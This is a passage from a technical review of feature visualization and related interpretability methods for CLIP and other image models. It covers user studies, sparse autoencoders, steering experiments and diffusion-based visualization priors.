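Goh and colleagues found it hard to make feature visualization work on the largest CLIP models, and they don't know why. The problem seems to be the technique, since they found multimodal neurons in CLIP models of every size they examined. Their most detailed results therefore come from a mid-sized model.

Even perfect pictures of individual neurons would leave some of CLIP's abilities unexplained. When OpenAI's researchers ran their own photographs through CLIP, it could often recognize that a picture came from San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighborhood. But they couldn't find a San Francisco neuron, or explain the recognition as a combination of simpler neurons such as "California" and "city". They suspect that the information lies in a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activation across many neurons, or in some more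 complicated structure.

Most of the people CLIP recognizes don't have their own neuron, and the model represents them through combinations of neurons. For example, the Trump neuron helps represent Mike Pence. The faceted objective could in principle be used to visualize such a combination, or direction, as well as a single neuron, because *f* can be any smooth enough function of the lower layer's activations. But a researcher would first have to find the direction, and browsing a catalog of individual neurons wouldn't reveal it.

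## Tests of feature visualization, and newer methods, since 2020

Goh and colleagues judged their images mostly by eye. The year before, a group in Tübingen had begun testing whether such images help people predict what a neuron does.

### What people learn from the images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people reference images for one neuron of GoogLeNet, some that activate it as much as possible and some as little as possible. The references were either synthetic images made with the 2017 method or real photographs from ImageNet. Participants then predicted which of two new photographs activates the neuron more.

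In the main experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs. Without references, they did little better than chance. The synthetic images therefore helped, but the photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, helped more. Participants also answered 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between people who knew about such networks and people who didn't. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. This is a reason for caution about galleries like the one in the CLIP article, which illustrate each neuron with a single picture.

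The two photographs came from opposite ends of the neuron's range, which made the task easier, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than to the result to expect with ordinary photographs. The photographic references may also have had an advantage because participants could match one photograph to another. But it's hard to call that advantage unfair, because people usually want to know how a network handles real photographs.

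One possible argument for feature visualization is that optimization isolates what causes a high activation, while photographs show only what accompanies it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this argument. They took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron and made two copies, one with a square patch over the area that affected the activation most and the other with the patch over an area that affected it little. Participants saw nine reference images and guessed which copy activated the neuron more.

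The experiment's 323 online participants were right 68% of the time with synthetic references and 60% of the time with none. They scored 66% to 67% with the alternatives, which were photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The differences between kinds of reference were not significant, and two of the researchers, who took the test as experts, also did about equally well with each kind. People with no references probably beat chance because covering the main object in a photograph usually matters more than covering the background.

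The nine synthetic images for each neuron were deliberately diverse, so the test didn't restrict feature visualization to one facet. Even so, the images gave people no clear advantage over photographs in the one area where they were expected to be better.

### How the network processes the images

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examined the network instead of the viewer. They used the class neurons in GoogLeNet's last layer because it is known what each one should respond to, such as a particular kind of cat. If an image optimized for that cat neuron shows the features the network uses to recognize such cats in photographs, the image and the photographs should activate similar neurons in earlier layers.

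For each layer, the researchers calculated how well the activations for the optimized image correlated with those for photographs of the same class. They rescaled the result so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where an image optimized for the cat class resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of airplanes do. The score rose only in the last third.

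A low score is more concerning in the middle layers than in the earliest ones. A synthetic image can have odd colors and textures and still show the right object, but many of the middle layers respond to parts of objects. The scores are probably low because optimization reaches a high activation through a path in the network that photographs seldom activate. The experiment covers only class neurons, though, so it doesn't show how far the problem extends to hidden neurons like those in the CLIP article.

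Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about what you can infer from a function's extremes. Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and you know exactly which images produce the highest and lowest values. If you guess 0.5 for any other image, you will never be wrong by more than 0.5. They showed that, for neural networks in general, no rule based on those two images can guarantee a smaller error. Nor can any rule guarantee that you can tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

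This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but people can still predict well in practice, as Borowski's participants did for photographs with extreme activations. The theorem seems most relevant to the middle of the activation range. In the hand-labeled checks of CLIP's "Ghana" neuron, for example, medium activations came mostly from a different kind of image than the strongest ones. Adding a picture for each facet would help somewhat, but a handful of pictures would still leave most of the function unknown.

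Someone with access to a network can also alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its behavior on photographs barely changes. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualization for exploring a network rather than for confirming a hypothesis, and always in combination with other evidence, such as dataset examples.

### Do these results apply to faceted images?

All three studies tested standard feature visualization on classifiers trained on ImageNet, so their results may not hold for faceted images of CLIP, which could work better or worse. If a CLIP neuron's top photographs all show the same facet, a viewer would learn more from a set of faceted images. But a viewer may also mistake what the theme supplied for something the neuron responds to.

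No published study seems to have tested whether images made with the faceted objective help people predict activations. Brown and Kvinge instead measured how much the images change when the example images change. Researchers could test prediction with a small change to Borowski's task. They could draw the test photographs from one facet at a time, then compare faceted images with real photographs sorted by the same themes. The layer-by-layer check would be easier because it needs no participants. Researchers could compare a neuron's face image with photographs of faces that activate the same neuron.

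### Finding the facets without choosing themes

The 2021 method depends on themes that the researcher chooses in advance, whereas the 2016 algorithm took its facets from clusters of real images. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) also clusters a neuron's top images, but by *g* ⊙ ∇*f*, the same estimate of lower-layer contributions that the faceted objective uses. In ImageNet classifiers, this separated a neuron's subjects better than clustering by raw activations did. The result gives some quantitative support for using this estimate, which Goh and colleagues had justified by visual inspection.

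Bu and Gandelsman get the facets from CLIP's architecture. An ordinary ResNet ends by averaging its activations over all positions in the image. CLIP's version ends with a set of attention heads, each of which computes its own weighted average, giving some positions more weight than others. Each head then converts the result into a contribution to the image's final vector, the one that CLIP compares with text. Slightly simplified, the final vector is

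$$\sum_{n}\sum_{h}\Big(\sum_i a_i^h\, z_i^n\Big)\, W^{n,h}$$

where *z* is the activation of neuron *n* at position *i*, *a* is the weight that head *h* gives to that position, and *W* is a fixed vector for that neuron and head. Each term of the outer sums belongs to one neuron-head pair. A neuron therefore affects the output in as many ways as there are heads, 48 in the model that Bu and Gandelsman mainly studied.

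To test this division, the researchers replaced each pair's contribution with its component along a single direction for that pair. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 70.7%, as expected, since the formula already makes each pair's contribution a number times a fixed vector. Allowing only one direction for each whole neuron lowered accuracy to 66.9%, so neurons evidently contribute to the output in more than one way. Most pairs also have little effect on accuracy, which fell by only about 5% when the researchers kept the most important 20% of pairs and replaced the rest with their average values.

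Since the final vector is comparable with text, one can label a pair by finding the words closest to its direction, but these words can miss part of what the pair responds to. For the pair that responds to butterfly clothing, they included "butterfly" but nothing about clothes. Bu and Gandelsman noticed the clothing by looking at the photographs to which the pair contributed most. Many pairs also remain polysemantic, and the method covers only the last layer before the attention heads. Goh and colleagues studied neurons in the same layer of RN50x4, while Bu and Gandelsman used two larger CLIP models.

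### Replacing neurons with learned directions

Sparse autoencoders go further and stop treating the neuron as the thing to explain. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations *x* as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j s_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a learned direction, and *s* is how strongly that direction is active for the current image. Training favors accurate reconstruction while keeping most of the *s* values at zero. Researchers hope that each direction will then represent one subject, even where the original neurons mix several. The researcher chooses how many directions to learn and how many may be active, but doesn't need to name any themes.

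*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to a version of CLIP built on a transformer instead of a ResNet. The researchers scored each neuron, and each direction the autoencoder learned, by how similar the images that activate it are to one another, giving more weight to images that activate it strongly. Even when the autoencoder had only as many directions as the layer had neurons, about 90% of the directions scored better than the original neurons. The researchers also asked people 1,000 questions about which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, and the majority answer matched the score 79% of the time.

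This evidence may apply less well to the neurons in the CLIP article. The original "neurons" in these tests were individual numbers in the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer, which may be harder to interpret than the channels of CLIP's ResNet. The main score also relied on DINOv2, a separate image model, to judge similarity. A neuron that responds to both a photograph of a spider and the written word "spider" would probably score badly because the two images look so different, so the score might not distinguish a good multimodal neuron from one that responds to unrelated things.

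The autoencoders also lose information. With 20 directions active at a time, they reconstructed about 67% of the variance in the activations. But the directions affect what a model does. When the researchers forced a "pencil" direction to be active in LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP to process images, and asked for a short love poem, the poem became increasingly about pencils.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured such effects on CLIP itself. They activated one direction at a time and recorded which of 5,000 concepts CLIP then favored. Only about 10% to 15% of directions in the deeper layers had a strong, specific effect, roughly the same share as for neurons. But there are many more directions than neurons, and in a sample of a quarter of each, the directions gave control over about 550 concepts, compared with about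 50 for the neurons. Suppressing selected directions also made CLIP more resistant to typographic attacks.

It is less clear whether autoencoders preserve what made CLIP's neurons interesting. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes an earlier study of the vectors that CLIP uses to compare images and text, in which most learned directions were active only for images or only for text. This doesn't contradict the 2021 findings, because "text" in that study means input to CLIP's text encoder, not words in an image. But it does mean that researchers can't assume an autoencoder will keep related facets together.

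### Priors from real images and image generators

People still need a picture or a set of examples to tell what a learned direction represents. Several newer methods try to make better pictures by taking the prior from real images. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the lower-layer activations of real reference images instead of maximizing the activation. For hidden neurons, it weights those lower-layer activations by their relevance to the neuron. In a study, 58 participants rated *VITAL*'s images well above those from MACO, although the paper's supplement notes low confidence in the images of hidden neurons.

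Other methods use a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a text prompt for such a generator. A language model fills in the blanks of a sentence, the generator draws the result, and the classifier under study processes the image. The program then adjusts the language model's input so that the next image activates the target neuron more. The optimization determines the theme of the image, which the researcher can read in the completed sentence.

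*DEXTER* tested its method on 30 ImageNet classes, with 100 images for each. On average, about 75 of the 100 images activated the target class, compared with 65 when the prompt was just the class name and 40 for DiffExplainer, an earlier method that optimizes a prompt without requiring it to be readable. Nearly all the gain over the class name came from classes where the classifier relies on incidental features. Where it relies on the object itself, the name alone did almost as well (86 images, compared with 88 for the new method). The method is therefore most useful for finding something unexpected, which is also what a faceted image should show.

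However, words can leave out visual detail. Participants in a 100-person study preferred *DEXTER*'s images for showing a feature's meaning or context, but DiffExplainer's for showing shape, texture and color. Carnemolla and colleagues didn't try the method on CLIP, where it would face another problem. Their generator, Stable Diffusion, processes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder, so the prior would not be independent of the kind of model under study.

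Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to both text prompts and hand-designed priors. Many features are hard to put into words, so a search over prompts may never reach them. A hand-designed penalty such as total variation adds an assumption about what images look like, and the finished picture mixes that assumption with what the neuron responds to. For example, a picture may be smooth only because the penalty favors smoothness. They also argue that the image with the highest score can be very unlike the images that typically activate a feature.

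Their alternative, EnergyDPS, draws many images instead of searching for the best one. It aims to sample from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where *p(x)* is how likely the diffusion model is to produce image *x*, *s(x)* is the activation of a direction learned by a variant of a sparse autoencoder, and *β* sets how strongly to favor high activations. Of all the ways to reach a given average activation, this one stays closest to the generator's ordinary images. In practice, the program estimates the finished image at each step of noise removal and nudges it toward a higher activation.

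Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 100 features of DINOv3, an image model trained without captions. Four people rated how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept, from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, and two AI models also rated it highest. But a clear concept isn't necessarily the right one, and unlike Borowski's participants, the raters didn't have to predict activations. The researchers acknowledge that a prior based on natural images can hide unnatural patterns that matter to the model. There is therefore still the old worry that generators add things the neuron doesn't respond to.

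One of Zhou and colleagues' experiments bears directly on faceted images, although they didn't design it for that. They steered the generator with two scores at once, a feature's activation and how well the image matched a fixed text prompt. As they gave the prompt more weight, the images became quite different, but the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. They treat this change as a distortion, whereas in faceted feature visualization changing the subject is the purpose, and the filter ∇*f* should limit how much irrelevant material the theme can add. But the experiment shows that images with very different subjects can activate a feature about equally, so a high activation alone doesn't show that the theme came from the feature.
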